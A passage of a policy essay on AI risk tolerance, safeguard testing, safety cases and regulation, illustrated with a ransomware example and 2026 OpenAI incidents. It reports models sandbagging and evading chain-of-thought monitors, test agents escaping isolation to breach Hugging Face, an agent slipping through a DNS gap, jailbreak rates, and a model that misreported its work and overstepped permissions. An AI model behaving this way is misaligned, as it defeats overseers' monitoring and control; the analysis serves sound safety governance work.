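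The first condition matches Ziosi and colleagues' general description of mitigation as reducing risk until it becomes acceptable. The second keeps a cautious developer or regulator from treating every extra restriction as an improvement. Under this definition, a developer can't excuse weak safeguards because adequate ones are expensive. If it can't afford any measure that brings the risk within the tolerance, it has to withhold the model.

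### Safeguards for the ransomware model

The model in the ransomware example adds $40 million a year to small firms' losses, because criminals make twice as many attempts and succeed 1.5 times as often. The tolerance is an increase of $25 million a year, so without a safety margin, the safeguards would have to remove at least $15 million of the added loss, or 37.5 per cent.

Suppose the developer limits how many firms one account can target in a day, so that attempts rise by only 20 per cent. Losses are then 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times the baseline of $20 million, or $36 million. The usage limits have cut the added loss by 60 per cent, to $16 million, which is within the tolerance. But a developer that keeps a margin of two has to double that estimate to $32 million, which exceeds the tolerance. To pass, its safeguards have to remove at least 69 per cent of the added loss, leaving at most $12.5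 million.

The table compares several options. The yearly costs are invented and include lost business.

| Safeguard | Attempts × success rate | Added loss | Added loss doubled | Within $25 million? | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 1.5 | $40 million | $80 million | No | None |
| Usage limits | 1.2 × 1.5 | $16 million | $32 million | No | $3 million |
| Refusing to help with break-ins | 2 × 1 | $20 million | $40 million | No | $6 million |
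| Strict usage limits | 1.05 × 1.5 | $11.5 million | $23 million | Yes | $5 million |
| Usage limits and refusals | 1.2 × 1 | $4 million | $8 million | Yes | $9 million |

Strict usage limits are the cheapest safeguard that brings the risk within tolerance. Refusals alone cost more and fail to do so because they don't reduce the number of attempts, although they are the obvious response to a model that has done well in a hacking test.

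Combining the ordinary limits with refusals costs $4 million more than the strict limits and prevents another $7.5 million of losses. A developer bound only by the tolerance could stop at the strict limits. A regulator that applied ALARP would probably require the combination, since its extra cost is smaller than the extra losses it prevents.

### Why safeguards need their own tests

The 60 per cent in this example is an estimate, and a test of the model's hacking skill provides no evidence for it. To test it, the developer would have to pay people to try to get round the usage limits, for instance by spreading one campaign over hundreds of accounts. If new accounts were cheap and easy to open, the limits might barely reduce the added loss from $40 million.

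The developer also has to test its safeguards together. Suppose it has two filters that each stop 60 per cent of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 16 per cent of requests get past both. If they fail on the same requests, such as those in a language that neither handles well, 40 per cent get through, the same as with one filter.

OpenAI reports on its models' capabilities and its safeguards separately. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. This is useful because a developer can measure a capability well and still know little about the safeguard meant to contain it.

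Even a good test of a safeguard doesn't measure residual risk directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, somebody who tried ten different wordings would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. It could also be higher if attackers learn from each refusal.

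A safeguard can also weaken as the model improves. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The lower count is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret because Astra is also better at hiding its intentions.

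A developer has to estimate the risk again after adding safeguards, and again whenever the model, the safeguards or the attackers change.

### Stop rules and ladders

Developers can set two kinds of rule for what happens when a model's risk passes a threshold. A stop rule ends work on the model. A ladder requires stronger safeguards at each higher level of risk and allows work to continue once they are in place.

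OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set one risk limit for deploying models and another for developing them further. SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks* reports that OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after mitigation. It would deploy only models rated medium or lower, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. Because the limits applied to the risk that remained after mitigation, better safeguards could bring a model back within them.

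The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adds requirements as a model's capabilities increase. A model at the High capability threshold needs safeguards before deployment. At Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, even if it has no plans to deploy the model. In both cases, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what is sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

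Safeguards that tighten as risk rises suit proportionate mitigation better than a rule that requires developers to stop at a threshold, because a model just over a threshold needs only modest protection. They also give developers a reason to build safeguards early, since having them in place allows work to continue. A stop rule can give developers a reason not to look for danger, or to dispute any test that reveals it.

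But matching safeguards to risk levels is safe only if an adequate safeguard exists at every level and the developer admits when it has none. Otherwise, a company could keep moving to higher levels, adding a slightly better filter each time, without ever having to stop. This is a good reason to include a stop rule at the highest level. The three early company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* did so by setting conditions for halting development and deployment if mitigations could not manage the risk.

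### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical in this domain if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act as an agent, including training and tests.

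OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold.

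OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recent flaws in a web browser component, and Astra discovered and used two other flaws that were previously unknown. In expert-led assessments, it also found a way to take control of a computer when its hardened browser opened a single file.

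The company then had to protect against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. To test for the second danger, it built a simulated environment with deliberately exposed targets and checked whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had already restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

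#### What the threshold decided

OpenAI wrote the threshold before anybody knew what Astra could do. It had already decided that this kind of skill required a response, that it would need safeguards during development as well as before release, and that it could not deploy the model until it judged the risk sufficiently minimised. The company could therefore act within a day of its preliminary conclusion, and announce that conclusion, without first debating whether such skills mattered.

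Most of the detail came later. OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks after agents in one of its tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August it also described a new rule that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. The two-week pause was a response to both the break-in and Astra. OpenAI had to judge for itself which jobs could resume, who would have access to the strongest functions and how much risk could remain.

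Some improvisation was unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could have specified every control for a 2026 model. But OpenAI had defined a Critical level more than two years earlier and was still building the matching protections when it needed them. This supports the argument for preparing safeguards while a dangerous capability is still some way off.

Under the older stop rule, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered a Critical model's score by two levels, to medium, before releasing it. The company might have reached the same conclusion, because it would have assigned that score too. But outsiders would at least have known how large a reduction it was claiming, which "sufficiently minimize" does not specify.

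#### Whether the response was proportionate

The restriction on cyber functions has the features of a proportionate safeguard. It withholds the most dangerous help from nearly everyone, gives vetted defenders access to that help, and leaves the model available for other work. Refusing all such requests would have denied defenders the help, while releasing the full model would have given it to criminals too. The restriction's effectiveness still depends on how well OpenAI vets people and on whether criminals can steal or borrow vetted users' accounts.

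Other safeguards are more burdensome. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but software connected directly to the model would have its task stopped.

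These drawbacks may be reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this properly, because the company has not stated a numerical limit on the risk it will tolerate. In the ransomware example, readers can see that strict usage limits pass and ordinary ones fail, whereas for Astra they can see only that the newer safeguards performed better than the older ones in the company's tests.

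### When the test causes the harm

A developer usually tests a model, decides how dangerous it is and then releases it or holds it back. In July 2026, the harm occurred during testing. OpenAI was evaluating its models' cyber skills when the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and then systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the main model involved was an internal research model that was about the size of Sol and that OpenAI had no plans to release.

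A rule that requires safeguards only at deployment offers no protection against an incident during testing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the agents were also working under reduced safeguards, which made the test more dangerous than ordinary use in that respect. Testers often have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they can learn little about a model's skills if it refuses every request. But they then face the inherent risk, while customers face only the residual risk that remains with safeguards in place. OpenAI later concluded from its own retrospective tests that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

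Isolation and monitoring during a dangerous test have to match what the model might do without its usual safeguards. But testers don't yet know what that is, which is why they run the test. If they wait for the result before choosing how strongly to isolate the model, they may choose too late. They need a cautious estimate beforehand, perhaps based on earlier models and lighter tests, with a safety margin added.

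Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which is how a proportionate system should allocate effort. But Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, in Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said that the company's new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". The July incident showed the main weakness of this proportionate approach, which is that safeguards matched to the assessed risk are inadequate whenever the assessment is too low. Some basic protections, such as monitoring every test in which a model can use tools, should probably apply whatever the assessment.

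OpenAI then tested its new monitoring on a recording of the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence about the next incident, because the engineers built the system knowing what had happened, and future agents may act differently or hide what they are doing.

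### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise found a gap in how its environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Up to that point, the new safeguard had worked well.

But the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff should have paused the run within half an hour under the August rule, unless they could show that the alert was false.

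The incident is a good argument for testing detection, the decision to intervene and the shutdown of the model together. A developer that measured only detection would have called this safeguard a success. In November OpenAI introduced a central system, Control Room, that blocks further output from a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It works even if the research program running the model ignores the instruction, which fixes an important weakness, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the instruction. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent results for the system, or figures on how often staff have used it and how many alerts were false.

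After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, then added two independent layers of protection against the same kind of escape. The pause was easier to justify by what the incident revealed than by the direct harm, which seems to have been slight, because a gap that let one agent question a chatbot might have let another attack a company. The pause was also easy to reverse. It did hurt OpenAI commercially, however, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited this competitive disadvantage as a reason for common industry standards.

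### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the models it had paused. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

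This decision differed from the one about Astra because the problem was the model's behavior, not a new capability. A model can become more dangerous while staying at the same capability threshold if it becomes less likely to stay within the limits set for it. A developer that checked only capabilities would have missed this increase in risk.

OpenAI's comparison with the previous model worked as a strict standard here. By treating a decline as a reason not to release, the company avoided the slow build-up of risk that a moving baseline can allow. But the published explanation does not establish how large a decline OpenAI would have tolerated, or whether it set that limit before seeing the results.

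The case is some evidence that internal safety tests can stop a release at a leading company. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to withhold an assistant that misleads its customers, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model that customers wanted but that was dangerous to other people.

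### Different safeguards at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI brought many of these changes together in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divided a model's life into three stages and required a safety review before a model could move to the next. In the table below, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
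| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI employees, for ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment enough to rely on it, so it trains frontier models without a live internet connection. It also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways around this isolation. Once employees start using a model, isolation offers less protection because the model may have access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI therefore tests alignment before employees use the model, including by replaying records of real coding work, and adds the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. Outsiders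 also test its most capable models before general release.

This ladder is based on access as well as capability, so it accounts for the setting, which a capability threshold leaves out. A developer using a ladder based only on capability would either restrict its researchers too much or protect the public too little. The ladder also covers the period before release, when the July and September incidents happened.

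At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. As in the Astra case, the result depends on what the company means by "sufficient". The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### Safety cases

OpenAI also wants to support such decisions with safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Several safety-critical industries have used them for years. For the ransomware model with strict usage limits, the main claim might be that it adds at most $12.5 million a year to small firms' losses, so that it stays within the tolerance even if the true figure is double the estimate. The developer would support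 this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

1. The scenarios cover the main ways in which criminals would use the model against small firms. Evidence: records of past attacks, and an independent search for other routes.
2. Without safeguards, the model would add about $40 million a year. Evidence: tests of the model and estimates by experts.
3. The usage limits keep the rise in attempts to 5 per cent. Evidence: a trial in which paid testers tried to get round them.
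4. If criminals find a way round the limits, the developer will notice and stop them before losses grow much. Evidence: drills, and results from earlier models.

A threshold table for the same model might have one relevant line, requiring usage limits if the model can choose victims without supervision. The developer could comply by adding limits that any criminal could avoid. In the safety case, such weak limits would make the third claim false, and the conclusion would no longer follow.

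Threshold tables and safety cases also differ in how they treat missing evidence. Under a threshold table, a developer usually adds safeguards because a test has shown a dangerous capability, so a weak test can leave it free to go ahead. To make a safety case, the developer has to give positive reasons to think the system is safe, so missing evidence counts against release. Anthropic used this approach for misalignment in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, includes its promise to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels.

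Safety cases suit advanced AI partly because no single test can show whether a model is safe. A developer can combine test scores, evidence of how well the model is isolated and records of its behaviour in one argument, and explain how far each supports the conclusion. The developer also has to write down its assumptions. If the case for the ransomware model assumes that a new account costs a criminal $200, and the price falls to $2, a reader can see that the third claim needs rechecking.

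However, a safety case does not replace a risk tolerance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable. A developer that leaves this open can write a strong safety case for whatever level of risk its model poses.

OpenAI's use of safety cases is still at an early stage. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's guidelines of 29 September cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by employees or customers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Yet *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by mid-November the company required an approved safety case for every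 research job in which a model acts as an agent. Safety cases that researchers can prepare so routinely are probably much simpler than those nuclear operators write. They may still be useful, but outsiders should not assume from the name that they are as rigorous.

#### Arguing for the conclusion one wants

The main objection to safety cases is that developers write them after deciding what they want to conclude. A team that hopes to launch a model next month will look harder for evidence that the model is safe than for evidence that it isn't. The team can also present the argument's weak parts briefly and its strong parts at length. A long, well-organised document may then persuade people more than the evidence justifies.

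During July's incident, the agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluation used a shared internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. If OpenAI had written a safety case for the evaluation just beforehand, it would probably have claimed, perhaps sincerely, that the agents could do neither, and it could have listed the controls meant to prevent both.

But a written claim is also easier to challenge than an unstated belief. A reviewer who read that the agents were isolated could have asked for a list of every service they could reach, and perhaps tried to send a message through each one. This might have exposed the problem, but only if the reviewer had enough time, skill and access, and somebody was willing to delay the test.

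OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against one-sided arguments. They provide for written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain what went wrong. They also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz likes that each of them can block a project, but would give the board and ordinary technical staff the same power, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He doubts that the full list of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about the habit of listing known risks one by one. The same worry applies to the first claim in the ransomware case.

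He also proposes that OpenAI count a model's attempt to break its rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because a safety case that leaves out blocked attempts overstates the model's alignment by crediting it for a clean record that was due to the safeguards.

Embedded outside assessors could help too, if they can see evidence the developer left out. A developer could also pay a second team to write the strongest case against release, and give decision-makers both documents. That would cost more, but far less than monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes a fifth of computing.

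The objection applies to threshold tables as well, since the developer chooses the tests and can interpret a borderline score in its own favour. A table leaves less room for this because a score is either above the threshold or below it, whereas a skilled writer can nearly always add another reason for optimism to a safety case. Tables are probably better for routine decisions with good tests because they are quick to use and hard to dispute. Safety cases are worth the extra effort at the highest risk levels, where tests can no longer rule out severe harm and release depends on the safeguards working. At those levels, the developer should set the safety case's main claim, including how much risk it will tolerate, before it has a finished model to defend.

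## Who sets the tolerance and who can enforce it

In the ransomware example, a government set the limit of $25 million a year and the developer had to meet it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and released the model. In aviation, the FAA publishes the figure of one in a billion, the manufacturer calculates whether its design meets it, and the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft. A manufacturer that thinks the figure is too strict can argue for a different one, but it can't adopt one on its own.

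### Developers, regulators and the public

The best argument for letting developers set the tolerance is that they know their models and can react quickly. They see unreleased versions, training records and reports of misuse long before anyone else. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of its preliminary conclusion, while an agency that had to consult first might have needed months.

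But a developer earns the revenue from a model while other people bear most of the harm. In the ransomware example, strict usage limits cost the developer $5 million a year and spare small firms $28.5 million in losses. A developer that pays nothing towards those losses saves money by leaving the limits out, and it can justify this by setting its tolerance above $40 million. If courts made it pay more than about 18 per cent of the losses, the limits would save it money. But a court would first have to establish which attacks the model had made possible. Knowing a model well also helps a company estimate the risk, but gives it no special insight into how much risk a small firm should have to bear.

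A regulator has no product to sell, can apply one limit to every company, and can track the total risk from all their models, which no single developer controls. It may also know more about attackers. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, US congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

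The main difficulty for regulators is access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because it could not run the tests properly. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked. A regulator in that position can set a limit but cannot tell whether a company has met it. Governments also have their own interests. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the American stock market.

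The public has a claim to decide because it bears the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. This was a personal judgement about AI as a whole, not an estimate for any one model. Even so, no electorate has agreed to odds anywhere near 1 in 4, and HSE would not let a single industrial plant expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year.

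Getting a usable limit from the public is much harder. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. These answers suggest a low tolerance, but nobody could derive a figure such as 1 in 10,000 from them. It would be more practical for elected representatives to choose the severity and likelihood of harm to tolerate, after hearings at which affected people can speak, and for specialists to turn that choice into tests. British nuclear regulation came fairly close to this when a public inquiry examined HSE's proposed limits.

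### A survey of 166 experts

Specialists themselves do not want companies to decide alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 did so. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. Participants worked in universities, government, companies and civil society, and rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for statements about who should set thresholds:

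| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last proposal was the least popular of all 98 statements. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

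The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. They may have been popular partly because the idea was vague, so each participant could imagine a panel on which their own side had a strong voice. The statement did not specify what happens when the members disagree. The experts also wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), which a panel has no power to do. To reconcile these answers, a panel could recommend a limit and a government could adopt it, giving reasons for any change.

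The experts gave the most support to seeking advice on thresholds from academic and research institutions (1.43). They gave less support to consulting the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and less still to consulting the general public (0.66). Some pointed out that laypeople often lack the technical knowledge to contribute, but laypeople don't need that knowledge to say how many deaths they would tolerate.

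Participants disagreed most about whether to base any thresholds on training compute. They were also sharply divided over whether capability thresholds should determine when to pause development, and whether companies should be mainly responsible for finding adequate safeguards. Responses averaged exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically prevent deployment, mainly because participants distrusted current risk estimates.

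Some of the disagreement matched employers' interests. Participants from the private sector were less supportive than the others (an average of 0.5 versus 1.33) of having developers notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. They were also neutral (−0.08) about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which the others supported (0.70). Koessler and colleagues recommend this method, which would require companies to say how much risk they accept.

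Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may have implied that they are. About 61 per cent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The survey took place almost two years before the breach at Hugging Face, and the participants might answer differently now.

### What companies have put in writing

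The arrangement the experts liked least is the usual one, and most companies have not used it to state a tolerance. In December 2025, researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each policy was scored from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that it didn't mention the practice. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

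The second column of figures covers the group of criteria that includes risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
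| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without any measurable condition. One of the criteria lets a company describe its tolerance in words, for example as a scenario, so the low scores do not simply reflect a lack of numbers.

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median of 18. It would score only 39 per cent in risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but to improve how they set risk tolerance they would have to look to other industries or do something new.

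The scores depend on a demanding standard that several of the same researchers helped to write and that they call aspirational. The researchers assessed written policies rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short policy may score badly. SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's policy contains more explicit commitments. The ranking is therefore much less certain than the companies' shared failure to state a tolerance.

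A written limit also helps little if the company can delete it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyber skills. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. There may have been a good reason, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. Few companies have described anyone inside who could object. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented in detail a role like a chief risk officer's.

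### When rivals lower their standards

Several companies measure their risk against that of competitors. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises that before doing so it will confirm that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

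OpenAI's clause follows from the argument for measuring marginal risk, since safeguards prevent little crime if criminals can switch to a rival's model. But if three companies each accept as much risk as the least careful of the other two, one company's lapse loosens the limit for all three, and none has a reason to tighten it first. The most useful part of the clause is probably its promise of a public announcement, which gives regulators and customers a chance to object before the lower standard becomes normal.

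Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge to avoid slowing its development, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

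A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace of development, and the public may be no safer. Amodei's September 2026 call for the whole industry to slow down and OpenAI's November proposal for a shared limit both fit this reasoning, since companies that stop together do not lose ground to one another.

There are also strong objections to the change, which Transformer reported under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when pausing is expensive and commercial pressure is greatest. The pledge now lapses in that situation, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. At Seoul, Anthropic committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That commitment had no exception for competition, so the new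 condition is difficult to reconcile with it.

On balance, the argument about rivals is a better explanation of why a company can't solve the problem alone than a reason to consider the remaining risk tolerable. A company that continues because its rivals do could say so, and report that its model exceeds the company's own limit.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws in force or about to take effect sets a numerical risk tolerance for AI. They differ in how much they require developers to document and in what the authorities can do afterwards.

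| Law | Does it fix a tolerance? | What the developer must write | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | No | Measurable risk tiers, criteria for accepting risk and a decision | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | No | A public framework with its own thresholds | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Published safety protocols | Fines |

#### The European Union

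The EU comes closest to requiring a tolerance. Under Commitment 4 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must define measurable capability tiers for each of the four required risks, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then makes that judgment, allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

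For the ransomware model, a developer might define one tier for writing scam emails, a second for choosing victims without supervision and a third for carrying out whole attacks. It could accept the first without safeguards and the second with strict usage limits. An official could check these measurable criteria. But the developer can comply without saying whether it would accept small firms losing an extra $25 million a year or $250 million. The Code therefore requires developers to write acceptance criteria, which need not include a tolerance expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm.

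The AI Act's duties also bind developers that have not signed the Code, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a developer for setting too loose a criterion, as well as for failing to follow it, but there is still no official figure to compare the criterion with.

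#### California and New York

The figures in California's SB 53 define which risks the law covers, not how much risk is tolerable. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. "Foreseeable and material" is not a probability, so two developers could read it very differently. Because the harm has to come from a single incident, ransomware could cost small firms $2 billion in a year through thousands of separate attacks without meeting the definition.

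California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments, which carry the least risk of a fine. However, Californians can read and criticise the frameworks, whereas the EU Code mainly requires developers to supply theirs to the AI Office.

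California has also shown that it will go to court, suing OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but this one came about four months after the breach.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law than to the EU's. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but lets them set their own risk tolerance.

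#### National governments without a frontier AI law

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Others include the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop them. It makes sense to define acceptable risks first, because officials with the power to stop a model would need a standard for deciding when to do so.

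The US government has already intervened without such a standard in federal law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, although Congress had not passed a federal AI law. Such intervention may protect people in an emergency, but developers can't prepare safeguards for a limit that nobody has published, and the public can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

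### Assessors inside the company

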